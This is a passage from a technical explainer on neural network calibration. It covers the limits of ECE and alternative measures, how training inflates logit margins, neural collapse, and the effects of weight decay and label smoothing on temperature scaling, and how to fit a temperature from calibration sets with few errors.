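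Roelofs and colleagues found that this bias grows as true calibration error shrinks, so it is largest after a successful correction. In a simulation with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

A model can have a very low ECE even if its confidences are uninformative. Chidambaram and Ge gave every prediction of a vision transformer the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy on a calibration set, and split the remaining probability equally among the other 999 ImageNet classes.

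| | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|--|--|--|--|
| Original network | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every input | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence gives one-fourteenth the ECE of temperature scaling, although it can't identify which predictions are wrong. Chidambaram and Ge conclude that studies should always report NLL or the Brier score alongside ECE. Their case is sound, but NLL overstates the damage here. About 1.31 of the 1.45 comes from errors, and most of that reflects the equal split among 999 classes, not the loss of information about which predictions to trust. AUROC, which would be exactly 0.5, measures that loss directly.

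### What other measures detect

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) catalogues 82 measures. A small example shows how some of them behave near certainty. Three two-class models each make 1,000 predictions and get 10 wrong. The near-certain model has confidence 0.9999 on every prediction, and the constant model has confidence 0.99 on every prediction. The varied model has confidence 0.999 on 900 predictions, with 1 error, and 0.91 on the other 100, with 9 errors.

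| | Near-certain | Constant | Varied |
|--|--|--|--|
| ECE (ten equal-width bins) | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score | 0.0200 | 0.0198 | 0.0184 |
| NLL | 0.092 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Average confidence on errors | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.919 |
| Average confidence on correct predictions | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A temperature of 2.0 turns the near-certain model into the constant model, which cuts ECE to zero and NLL by 39% but leaves AUROC at 0.50. The varied model's confidence separates errors from correct predictions far better, yet its ECE is no lower than the constant model's.

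Smooth calibration error removes the jumps at bin edges. It multiplies each difference between correctness (1 or 0) and confidence by a weight that depends on confidence, averages the products, and takes the largest absolute average that any allowed weighting can produce. Weights must lie between −1 and 1 and can change no faster than confidence does. In the bin-edge example above, smooth calibration error is only 0.0002 after the nudge, while ECE is 0.18. But for a model that is always certain, smooth calibration error still equals the error rate. It is also just 0.001 in the cancellation example, because 0.92 and 0.99 are close together as probabilities, even though they correspond to error rates of 8% and 1%. For ordinary bins, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to ECE. With fifteen bins, that adds 6.7 percentage points, which is much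 larger than most published ECE values.

Classwise ECE calculates a separate error for each class and averages them, so it detects gaps that cancel between classes in ordinary ECE. If equally frequent "cat" and "dog" predictions all have confidence 0.95, but the cat predictions are right 91% of the time and the dog predictions 99%, ordinary ECE is zero and classwise ECE is 0.04. With many classes, most probabilities are close to zero, and their tiny gaps dilute the average. A probability of 0.001 for something that happens 1% of the time adds a gap of only 0.009, though it is wrong by a factor of ten. The same problem arises near 1, where a confidence of 0.999 with an accuracy of 0.99 also gives a gap of 0.009.

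The Brier score barely distinguishes the three models, since a wrong prediction scores 1.96 at confidence 0.99 and 2.00 at 0.9999. NLL separates them clearly, but a few extreme cases can dominate it. Lane notes that this is a danger when some test labels are wrong, because a single mislabelled example at confidence 0.999999 adds 13.8 to the total. A lower NLL also does not guarantee better calibration. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) minimised NLL to train a small network that sets a temperature for each image. Between the 30th and 80th passes through the data, NLL fell by 15% while ECE rose by 8%.

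Another measure in Lane's catalogue, the entropic calibration difference, averages confidence minus correctness, weighted by the log-odds of the confidence. As shown earlier for two classes, fitting T makes this weighted average zero on the calibration set, so the measure is informative only on new data.

Average confidence on errors shows most directly whether a model makes its mistakes with near certainty. It needs a baseline, because even a calibrated model makes some errors at high confidence. The varied model, for example, has an average confidence of 0.919 on its errors. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence on both errors and correct predictions, so the gap between the two averages matters more than either one. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes a related score, MacroCE, which averages the calibration error on correct predictions and the calibration error on incorrect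 ones, giving both equal weight however rare the errors are. Any model with constant confidence scores 0.5, and the varied model scores 0.46. MacroCE is lowest when every correct prediction has confidence 1 and every error has confidence 0, so it rewards error discrimination more than calibration.

### How many labels a measurement needs

Rare errors make calibration hard to measure. Wang proves a limit on how accurately any method can estimate ECE from m randomly chosen labelled examples. The proof assumes that the gap between accuracy and confidence changes at most L times as fast as confidence does. In the worst case, the typical error of the best possible estimate is then about

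(L × ε / m)^(1/3),

where ε is the model's error rate. Binning achieves this rate. With B bins, the gap can vary by L/B within each bin, so cancellation can hide errors of about that size. Each bin has about m/B labels, which produces random noise of about √(εB/m). More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise, and the best compromise gives the formula. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, had already bounded the bias of both kinds of bins and derived an optimal number of them. Wang adds the role of the error rate and shows that no other method can do better, apart from a logarithmic factor.

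Rearranging the formula shows that measuring ECE to within δ takes roughly Lε/δ³ labels. The table uses L = 1 and sets δ to half the error rate. The formula omits constant factors, so the numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Error rate | Precision wanted | Labels needed |
|--|--|--|
| 10% | 5% | 800 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 8,000,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the error rate multiplies the number of labels needed by a hundred. With a fixed number of labels, the same drop only halves the absolute uncertainty. Wang also finds a threshold at about one expected error in the sample. Below it, no method can detect even miscalibration as large as the error rate itself. The earlier test of two models on 100 examples is right at this threshold.

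Wang argues that the CIFAR-100 result of Guo and colleagues, an ECE of 1.26% after temperature scaling, lies below the noise floor. With 10,000 test images, an error rate of 27.8% and L = 1, the formula gives a floor of about 3%. The improvement from 16.5% is far too large to be noise, but the final value could plausibly be 3% instead of 1%. This reading is pessimistic because the limit applies to the worst calibration curves the assumption allows, which wiggle finely above and below the diagonal.

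Uniform overconfidence is much easier to detect, because one can compare average confidence with accuracy. At an error rate of 1%, 10,000 labels give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points for accuracy. However, the assumption about L may be too optimistic for networks with widely separated logits. If nearly all confidences lie between 0.99 and 1, accuracy may change a lot over that short interval, which makes L large. Wang estimates L at 1.41 for Llama-3.1-405B on MMLU, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.02.

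It helps if an auditor can use confidence to choose which predictions to label, because the limit then becomes √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L. Wang's test on MMLU used 2,000 labels chosen this way to estimate ECE to within about 0.9 percentage points for each of three models.

### Numbers that show whether temperature scaling worked

A few measurements on test data not used to fit the temperature, taken before and after scaling, cover the main ways ECE can mislead.

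| Measurement | What to look for |
|--|--|
| Number of errors in the test set | At least 100, which fixes the error rate to within about 10% of its value |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, with its standard error | Close to zero after scaling |
| ECE with equal-mass bins | No higher than a calibrated model would score by chance |
| NLL | Lower after scaling |
| Average confidence on errors and on correct predictions | A clear gap between the two |
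| AUROC | Well above 0.5 |

To estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance, one can keep the scaled confidences, randomly mark each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence, and recalculate ECE many times. If the first four rows look good but the last two do not, scaling has corrected the model's average confidence, but its confidences still do not separate errors from correct predictions.

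The tables in Guo et al. provide some of the numbers needed for this check. On CIFAR-10, the 110-layer ResNet made 621 errors, and temperature scaling cut its ECE by 82% and its NLL by 36%, from 0.33 to 0.21. On SVHN, the network made about 515 errors. Its ECE fell by 61%, but its NLL fell by only 2.5%, from 0.084 to 0.082. The tables don't include AUROC or the average confidence on errors, so we can't tell how many of the roughly 515 errors still had near-certain confidence after scaling.

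## How training drives logits apart

Near-certain confidence is a by-product of minimising cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is the NLL on the training examples. A network can lower it by getting more labels right or by becoming more certain of the labels it already gets right. Once the network fits every training label, it can lower the loss only by widening its logit margins.

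### Why margins keep growing

With two classes, an example that the network gets right with margin m has a loss of log(1 + exp(−m)), which is close to exp(−m) when m is large. The loss is 0.0067 at margin 5, 0.000045 at margin 10 and 0.0000003 at margin 15. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If a network ranks the true class first on every training example, doubling the weights of its final linear layer doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights minimizes it.

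Growth slows down because the slope of the loss shrinks along with the loss itself. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its margin on its only training example is also w. Gradient descent with very small steps then follows

dw/dt = exp(−w), which gives w ≈ log t

after a long training time t. The loss is about 1/t. Training ten times as long adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the margin and cuts the loss to a tenth.

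Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same thing happens with many weights and many examples. Their theorem covers linear models on linearly separable data, meaning that some choice of weights gets every training example right. From any starting point, and with small enough steps, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

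where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ is the one a support vector machine would choose, with the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. Gradient descent finds it because the examples with the smallest margins have by far the largest gradients, and so come to determine where the weights point. A similar result holds for many classes, where the true class's lead over every rival grows at least as fast as log t.

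Margins also grow on new inputs, including those the model gets wrong. In the two-class case, a new input x on either side of the boundary has a margin of about |ŵ·x| log t. Soudry and colleagues show that if the limiting classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises in proportion to log t. They observed the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

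| Passes through the data | Norm of last-layer weights | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes as training went on, yet its validation loss more than doubled. If errors account for nearly all of the loss, the average loss per error rose from 4.2 to 13.3, and the typical probability the network assigned to the true class when it was wrong fell from about 1.5% to about two in a million.

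Chidambaram and Ge's ResNeXt-50 networks reached average margins of 13 to 16 on training images. The table lists the corresponding logits.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|--|--|--|--|
| Mean largest logit | 14.6 | 18.6 | 11.5 |
| Mean second-largest logit | 0.4 | 5.5 | −4.2 |
| Difference | 14.2 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| Odds of the top class over the runner-up at that margin | 1.5 million to 1 | 520,000 to 1 | 6.7 million to 1 |

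Chidambaram and Ge use these figures to justify their definition of an interpolating model. The definition requires that, on every training example, the true class's logit exceed each of the others by more than log k, where k is the number of classes, and that the other logits stay within a constant of one another. This threshold is 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred, so the average margins are about three to seven times as large as the definition requires. The averages don't prove that every example meets the condition, but they make it plausible.

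The theorem applies to the last layer of a deep network if the layers below stop changing and their outputs are separable, but it doesn't cover the whole network. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result about direction to linear networks of any depth, and shows that it fails for losses that decay much more slowly than an exponential. The direction can also depend on the optimiser. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam settled on a different one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the basic result as a standard example of how an optimiser selects one solution among many that fit the training data.

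Margin growth alone does not make temperature scaling fail, because once the direction of the weights has settled, further training multiplies the margins on all inputs by about the same factor. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles log t and so roughly doubles the margins, which a temperature of 2 would undo. Temperature scaling fails only if training also distorts the relative sizes of the margins, so that they no longer track the chance that a prediction is correct.

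### Neural collapse

One candidate for such a distortion is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). A network's features are the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which the final linear layer computes the logits. When training continues after the network fits every label, the features of each class shrink towards their mean. The class means spread out until they are equally far from their common centre, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The final layer's weights line up with the class means, and the network in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest to the input's features.

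*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) notes that this arrangement is provably optimal for standard training objectives. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the conditions it needs, including training well past zero error and having at most one more class than feature dimensions. A language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens usually has too many classes, so arguments from neural collapse apply most directly to image classifiers.

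Collapse can erase the difference in margin between easy and hard inputs. Suppose a training set contains sharp and blurred photographs of cats. Partway through training, the sharp ones might have a margin of 12 and the blurred ones, which look more like dogs, a margin of 4. Under complete collapse, they all have the same features, and therefore the same logits and margin. This does no harm on the training set, where every prediction is right. But if the network places a new, blurred photograph of a dog close to the mean of the cat features, it classifies the dog as a cat with nearly the same confidence as it has for a sharp photograph of a cat.

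Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs to look for this effect. They measured how tightly the features of test images clustered around the mean of the class the network predicted, right or wrong. The clusters tightened throughout training, and the entropy of the predictions fell, for both correctly classified and misclassified images. After epoch 350, the average loss on misclassified images rose, and so did ECE. They conclude that excessive collapse makes a network overconfident in its errors. The timing is consistent with this, but they also cut the learning rate at epoch 350, so the experiment doesn't isolate collapse as the cause.

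### The case for a single temperature

Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, reach the opposite conclusion from neural collapse. Under complete collapse with K classes, a training example has a logit of R for its own class and −R/(K − 1) for each of the others, up to a constant added to every logit. R is the length of the features multiplied by the length of the final layer's weights. Since the geometry is fixed, only R can still change. Minimising cross-entropy pushes it upwards without limit, which makes it too large for new data. Temperature scaling replaces R with R/T, so it corrects exactly the quantity that training has overfitted.

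This account would explain why a single temperature so often works, and why vector scaling, which can give each class its own multiplier, learned nearly equal multipliers in the original CIFAR-100 experiments. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*. They built the symmetrical geometry into the final layer and varied the layer's scale on CIFAR-10. Confidence rose with the scale, while accuracy barely changed.

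The argument is convincing for average confidence, but complete collapse on new data would also give every input the same margin. A temperature could then bring ECE to zero while AUROC stayed at 0.5, as in the earlier equal-margin example. Real networks collapse less completely on test images than on training images, and partial collapse may be harder to correct. Margins still differ, but they may fall within a narrow range while accuracy varies widely. No temperature can then match confidence to accuracy, as in the earlier example with margins between 12 and 16. Panchenko and colleagues add that the amount of overfitting may differ from class to class.

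The two readings lead to different predictions about networks whose features are more tightly compressed. After temperature scaling, these networks should be at least as well calibrated as others if only scale needs correcting, but worse calibrated if compression destroys information about difficulty. Experiments with weight decay and label smoothing, two common ways to regularize a network during training, provide evidence on this question.

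### Weight decay and the last few layers

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the training loss, which stops the weights from growing without limit. Label smoothing changes the targets by taking a small share δ of the probability away from the true class and spreading it evenly over all K classes. With ten classes and δ = 0.05, the target is 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others.

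Guo, Ross and colleagues analysed both methods in a simplified model that treats the features of each training example as free variables. In their solution, every training example ends up with the same margin,

m = log(K/s − K + 1), with s = δ + λ√(KN),

where N is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of weight decay, averaged geometrically over weights and features. The formula requires s to be below 1. As s approaches zero, the margin goes to infinity, as it does without any restraint. With ten classes, s = 0.001 gives a margin of 9.2 and s = 0.05 gives 5.3. In this model, both methods limit the scale of the logits, but neither prevents collapse.

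Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, studied how weight decay affects calibratability, their term for how well calibrated a model is after a given correction such as temperature scaling. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with different strengths of weight decay. Stronger weight decay reduced ECE before scaling, though too much did harm. ECE after scaling, however, rose steadily with the strength of weight decay. A network trained with stronger weight decay can therefore be better calibrated than one trained with weaker weight decay before temperature scaling, but worse after it. ECE after scaling also rose as training went on.

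They then compared several training methods on four image datasets and two network architectures. The results below are for one architecture on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE after scaling | NLL after scaling |
|--|--|--|--|
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | 73.8% | 2.61% | 0.99 |
| Weight decay of 0.0005 | 77.3% | 4.60% | 0.92 |
| Label smoothing | 76.2% | 4.41% | 1.05 |
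| Layer freezing, weight decay of 0.0005 | 75.5% | 0.93% | 0.86 |

Stronger weight decay gave a higher ECE after scaling in all eight combinations of dataset and architecture. On CIFAR-100, though, it also raised accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered NLL after scaling, so the probabilities were better overall even though calibration was worse. NLL also fell on CIFAR-10 but rose on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Whether stronger weight decay is worth the higher ECE therefore depends on the task.

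To find where in the network the problem arises, Wang and Zhang trained linear classifiers on the outputs of successive layers, fitted a temperature to each classifier and measured the remaining ECE. Accuracy rose with depth, but ECE after temperature scaling fell through the early and middle layers and then rose sharply in the last few. In the 18-layer ResNet, moving from layer 15 to layer 17 raised accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points on average but increased ECE substantially. Networks trained with different weight decay had almost the same ECE at layers 11 and 13 and diverged only after that.

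The last few layers also discarded the most information about the image. Wang and Zhang trained small decoder networks to reconstruct the image from each layer's output. The reconstruction error jumped in the last layers, especially under strong weight decay, and was closely correlated with ECE after scaling. A related experiment suggests that keeping logits small does not by itself preserve variety in a network's outputs. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from a starting point with unusually small logits. At the end of training, its logits had 59 independent directions, compared with 99 for the ordinary network.

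To test whether the correlation between compression and poor calibration is causal, Wang and Zhang also froze the top layers early in training and let the rest continue to learn. Earlier freezing improved ECE after temperature scaling but reduced accuracy, and a good compromise depended heavily on which layers they froze and when.

Their proposed remedy, progressively layer-peeled training, avoids choosing a single freezing point. It divides the layers into groups and training into the same number of phases, and freezes one more group after each phase, starting with the one nearest the output. For the 18-layer ResNet, with eleven groups and 350 passes through the data, the final classifier stops learning after about 32 passes, and only the group nearest the input is still learning in the last phase. The idea is that a briefly trained final classifier puts less pressure on the layers below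 to compress their features.

On CIFAR-100, layer freezing lowered ECE after scaling to 0.93%, from 4.60% with ordinary training at the same weight decay. Even a perfectly calibrated network would have a measured ECE of roughly 0.93% on 10,000 test images because of sampling noise. Layer freezing also reduced accuracy by 1.8 points, or by 3.9 points with the other architecture. Compared with the weaker weight decay, it gave a lower ECE after scaling in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was SVHN with one of the architectures, where ECE was already only 0.44%.

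These results support the view that compression destroys useful information, since freezing the top layers reduces both compression and the error that remains after temperature scaling. However, the experiments used small images, and the calibration and test data came from the same source. Wang and Zhang list larger datasets, pre-trained networks and shifts in the data as open questions.

### Label smoothing and similar penalties

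Label smoothing once looked like a substitute for temperature scaling. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that smoothing with δ = 0.1 reduced ECE to 3.5%, clearly better than an ordinary network without temperature scaling. In machine translation, smoothing improved calibration and translation quality but worsened NLL.

Label smoothing gives each example a finite optimal margin. With ten classes and δ = 0.05, the loss is lowest when the true class is 0.955/0.005 = 191 times as probable as each of the others, which means a margin of 5.3. Going beyond that margin increases the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) shows that a family of penalties on the logits has this effect. In a linear classifier trained on simulated data, ordinary training kept pushing the logits further out, while a penalty made them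 cluster around a target value, tightly on training examples and more loosely on test examples. Easy examples, which would otherwise get larger margins, stay close to the same target as hard ones.

Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), studied how this clustering affects later calibration. They trained 32-layer ResNets on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of articles in 20 classes. The table compares their results with those of Guo, Ross and colleagues, who used ResNets with 18 and 50 layers. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

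| Network and data | Ordinary training: ECE before and after scaling | Label smoothing: ECE before and after scaling |
|--|--|--|
| ResNet-32, SVHN | 3.0%, 0.7% | 1.8%, 1.4% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 6.4%, 1.0% | 2.7%, 2.5% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 19.5%, 1.4% | 2.3%, 1.4% |
| Text network, 20 Newsgroups | 20.8%, 3.1% | 5.9%, 5.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.1%, 1.4% | 3.8%, 1.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 9.9%, 5.6% | 6.7%, 6.5% |
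| ResNet-50, STL-10 | 10.5%, 1.3% | 12.5%, 2.1% |

Before scaling, label smoothing had the lower ECE in six of the seven rows. After scaling, ordinary training had the lower ECE in six and tied in the other. Wang and colleagues' ordinary networks needed temperatures between 1.8 and 4.2, while the smoothed ones needed values close to 1. Smoothing had already brought average confidence close to accuracy, so temperature scaling had little left to correct and couldn't fix the remaining errors. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network was still overconfident on its less certain predictions after scaling.

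The comparison is slightly unfair to label smoothing, because Wang and colleagues chose the strength that gave the lowest ECE before scaling. A weaker setting might have done better after scaling. But they also tracked the lowest ECE achievable with any temperature throughout training. This minimum began to rise after about 10 of the 200 epochs on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and after about 100 on CIFAR-100. Stronger smoothing made it rise earlier and further.

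To explain the loss, Wang and colleagues measured each training image's difficulty by when the network began to classify it correctly for good. With ordinary training, the largest logits spread over a wide range and partly separated images learned early from those learned late. With label smoothing, the largest logits fell in a narrow band where the two groups overlapped.

Guo, Ross and colleagues give a compatible explanation based on the geometry of the features. Label smoothing made features collapse faster and into tighter clusters, and it kept weights and features small. The resulting smaller logits reduce overconfidence, which explains why label smoothing usually improves calibration before temperature scaling. However, the tighter clusters make errors harder to distinguish from correct predictions. They present label smoothing as good for calibration because a well-chosen smoothing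 strength can make temperature scaling unnecessary, but in their results ordinary training is better calibrated once a temperature is fitted.

The more collapsed networks ended up worse calibrated after scaling, which also counts against the simplest version of the argument that collapse leaves only the scale to correct. The differences are often small, though, and a single temperature still removed most of the calibration error in six of the seven ordinary networks.

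The loss of information also makes errors harder to distinguish from correct predictions, as in the CIFAR-10 results described earlier, where label smoothing lowered AUROC. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later found that most methods meant to improve confidence estimates make misclassified inputs harder to detect.

Other penalties gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues tested a penalty on the absolute size of the logits, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, ECE after temperature scaling was 2.7% with the logit penalty and 1.4% with focal loss, compared with 1.0% for ordinary training. On 20 Newsgroups, however, ECE was lower with the logit penalty (2.7%) than with ordinary training (3.1%).

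In the same study, reversing focal loss to give more weight to examples that the network is already confident about made overconfidence worse before scaling, as expected. After scaling, however, it gave a lower ECE than ordinary training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ordinary training was still best on SVHN, and mild focal loss was best on 20 Newsgroups. A severely overconfident network can therefore be well calibrated after scaling, provided that its margins still carry information about difficulty.

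*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports experiments on ImageNet and corrupted versions of its images, and recommends training without label smoothing and fitting a temperature afterwards. This is because label smoothing shifts confidence much as a temperature does, but without fitting the size of the shift to data.

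## Fitting the temperature when the calibration set holds few mistakes

Fitting a temperature amounts to estimating how often confident predictions are wrong, and most of the evidence comes from the mistakes in the calibration set. An accurate network makes few mistakes, so the fitted temperature may depend on a handful of examples.

### The condition that the fitted temperature satisfies

Write β for 1/T, as before. For an example with logits zₖ and true class y, the NLL after scaling is

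log Σₖ exp(β zₖ) − β z_y

The derivative of the first term with respect to β is Σₖ pₖ zₖ, where the p's are the scaled probabilities. This is the expected logit when one draws the class from those probabilities. The total NLL is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means that

average of z_y = average of Σₖ pₖ zₖ

over the calibration set. At the fitted T, the mean logit of the true class equals its expected value under the scaled model. Mozafari, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Attended Temperature Scaling*, derived this condition to explain when the fit goes wrong. Mattei and Loureiro add that the second derivative is the average variance of the logits. It is never negative, so the loss is convex in β, and they prove that a single misclassified example is enough to guarantee a unique minimum.

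With two classes, this is the condition given earlier, that m × (confidence − accuracy) averages to zero. With c for the scaled confidence of an input with margin m, it can be written as a balance between correct predictions and errors:

sum of m(1 − c) over correct predictions = sum of mc over errors

Correct predictions pull T towards zero and errors push it up. Before scaling, a correct prediction at margin 10 contributes 0.00045 to the left-hand side, while an error at the same margin contributes 10 to the right-hand side. One such error outweighs 22,000 correct predictions. As T rises, confidence falls and the two sums approach each other. If all inputs have the same margin, they meet at

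T = m / log(number right / number wrong)

The equation is easy to solve numerically, but some software does it badly. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that most packages search over T, even though the loss is not convex in T, and that the usual optimiser's step size sometimes led to a poor solution. They instead search over β, using bisection to find the zero of the derivative. In their benchmark, this was faster than four existing implementations and gave an equal or lower test loss.

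### Calibration sets without errors

If the calibration set contains no errors, the right-hand side of the balance is zero and the left-hand side is positive at every temperature. The NLL therefore keeps falling as T approaches zero and every prediction's confidence approaches 1. The optimizer returns a small positive number that depends on its search limits or stopping rule, and scaling makes the network more confident.

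Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 10 on every input and a true error rate of 0.1%. The right temperature is 10 / log 999 = 1.45, which lowers confidence from 0.99995 to 0.999. With 500 calibration examples, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Errors among 500 | Probability | Fitted T | Confidence after scaling |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 61% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.61 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 8% | 1.81 | 0.996 |
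| 3 | 1% | 1.96 | 0.994 |

No calibration set of 500 examples gives the right temperature, and the most likely outcome is a temperature that makes an overconfident network completely certain. This barely shows up in ECE, since confidence is only 0.1 percentage points too high, but it does show up in NLL, because an error that adds 10 to the total at T = 1 adds 100 at T = 0.1.

Mattei and Loureiro offer two explanations for a calibration set without errors. The network may have learned a relationship with no exceptions, in which case full certainty is correct. They consider it more realistic that the set is too small. The labels are not enough to tell which is true. At the usual 95% level, 500 correct predictions are compatible with any error rate up to about 0.6%, which at margin 10 allows any temperature up to 1.96. For an error rate ε, reducing the chance of an error-free set to 5% takes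 about 3/ε labels, or 3,000 in this example. If the network fits every training label, adding labels from its training images would not help.

### How many labels a precise temperature needs

Wang argues in an appendix to *The Verification Tax* that "rare errors make temperature estimation easier". The argument uses Fisher information, which measures how much each labelled example narrows down the value of T. With n examples, the variance of the fitted T is roughly 1 / (n × information). Wang assumes that the right temperature is 1, so that a confidence p is also the chance of being right, and obtains

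information = average of p(1 − p) × log²(p / (1 − p))

If nearly all confidences are close to 1 − ε, this is about ε log²(1/ε). This quantity shrinks as ε approaches zero, because ε falls faster than log²(1/ε) rises. Wang incorrectly states that it grows. The approximation peaks at ε = 0.135, and the exact expression peaks at about 0.083.

The argument is partly right, because a rarer error occurs at a larger scaled margin and provides more information about T. But the number of errors falls faster than the information per error rises. The table uses the exact expression for the relative precision of T when all inputs share one margin. This expression holds whatever the right temperature is.

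| Error rate | Information per label | Information per error | Labels needed to fix T to within 5% | Errors among them | Uncertainty in the scaled chance of error |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 10% | 0.43 | 4.3 | 920 | 92 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.21 | 21 | 1,900 | 19 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 0.048 | 48 | 8,400 | 8 | 34% |
| 0.01% | 0.0085 | 85 | 47,000 | 5 | 46% |

Both "within 5%" and the last column refer to one standard error, and the bottom rows are rough because the formula assumes a large sample. The last column matters more to a user than the precision of T, because the chance of error depends exponentially on 1/T, so a small relative mistake in T becomes a large one in the estimated chance of error. The relative uncertainty of that estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of errors, however many labels it took to find them.

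The same appendix concludes that fitting a temperature is about twenty times as data-efficient as estimating ECE without assuming any shape for the calibration curve. However, putting the appendix's own numbers into Wang's formula gives a ratio of 0.58, not the stated 0.05, so the advantage is less than twofold, ignoring constant factors. Estimating one number still takes less data than estimating a whole curve, provided that some temperature fits the curve.

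*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) reports simulations with 500 trials at each of seven calibration-set sizes, from 128 to 8,192. The error in the fitted 1/T and the excess loss both fell as the sets grew. The paper also reports temperatures fitted without direct access to the scores, using only yes-or-no answers about whether a score exceeded a random threshold. These fits became less stable as the scores grew more extreme when the thresholds were evenly spread, but stayed more accurate when the thresholds were concentrated near 0 and 1.

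On real data, Berta and colleagues tested stopping training based on the validation loss after temperature scaling, using 196 tabular datasets. This usually helped on the larger datasets, but the results were noisier on small or easy ones, which have the fewest errors. Guo, Tao and colleagues varied the size of the calibration set for a vision transformer on ImageNet and found that the ECE of temperature scaling levelled off at moderate sizes. Once T is precise, more labels don't help because the remaining error comes from the shape of the calibration curve.

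### A few errors with very large margins

Errors can also push the temperature too high. Suppose a two-class network classifies 800 inputs with a margin of 8 and 99% accuracy, and another 200 with a margin of 12 and 60% accuracy. The second group might contain an unfamiliar kind of image that the network confuses with a familiar one. Its 80 errors account for 94% of the total NLL before scaling, so they largely determine the fitted temperature.

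| | Before scaling | After scaling (T = 4.36) |
|--|--|--|
| Confidence at margin 8 (accuracy 99%) | 99.97% | 86% |
| Confidence at margin 12 (accuracy 60%) | 99.999% | 94% |
| NLL | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| ECE | 8.8% | 17.0% |

Scaling cuts NLL by almost two-thirds and nearly doubles ECE. The large group, which was almost perfectly calibrated, is now underconfident by 13 percentage points, and the small group is still overconfident by 34. If a hospital reviews every case with confidence below 0.90, it will now review the 800 easy cases, which contain 8 errors, and accept the 200 hard ones, which contain 80.

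The earlier split of the expected loss shows that the whole improvement in NLL is an improvement in calibration, as NLL measures it. Berta and colleagues treat grouping loss and irreducible uncertainty as one term, refinement error, and prove that it equals the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the scores. Here that correction would replace the two confidences with 0.99 and 0.60, for an NLL of 0.18. Scaling cannot change this term, so NLL falls only because the calibration error falls, from 0.84 to 0.19.

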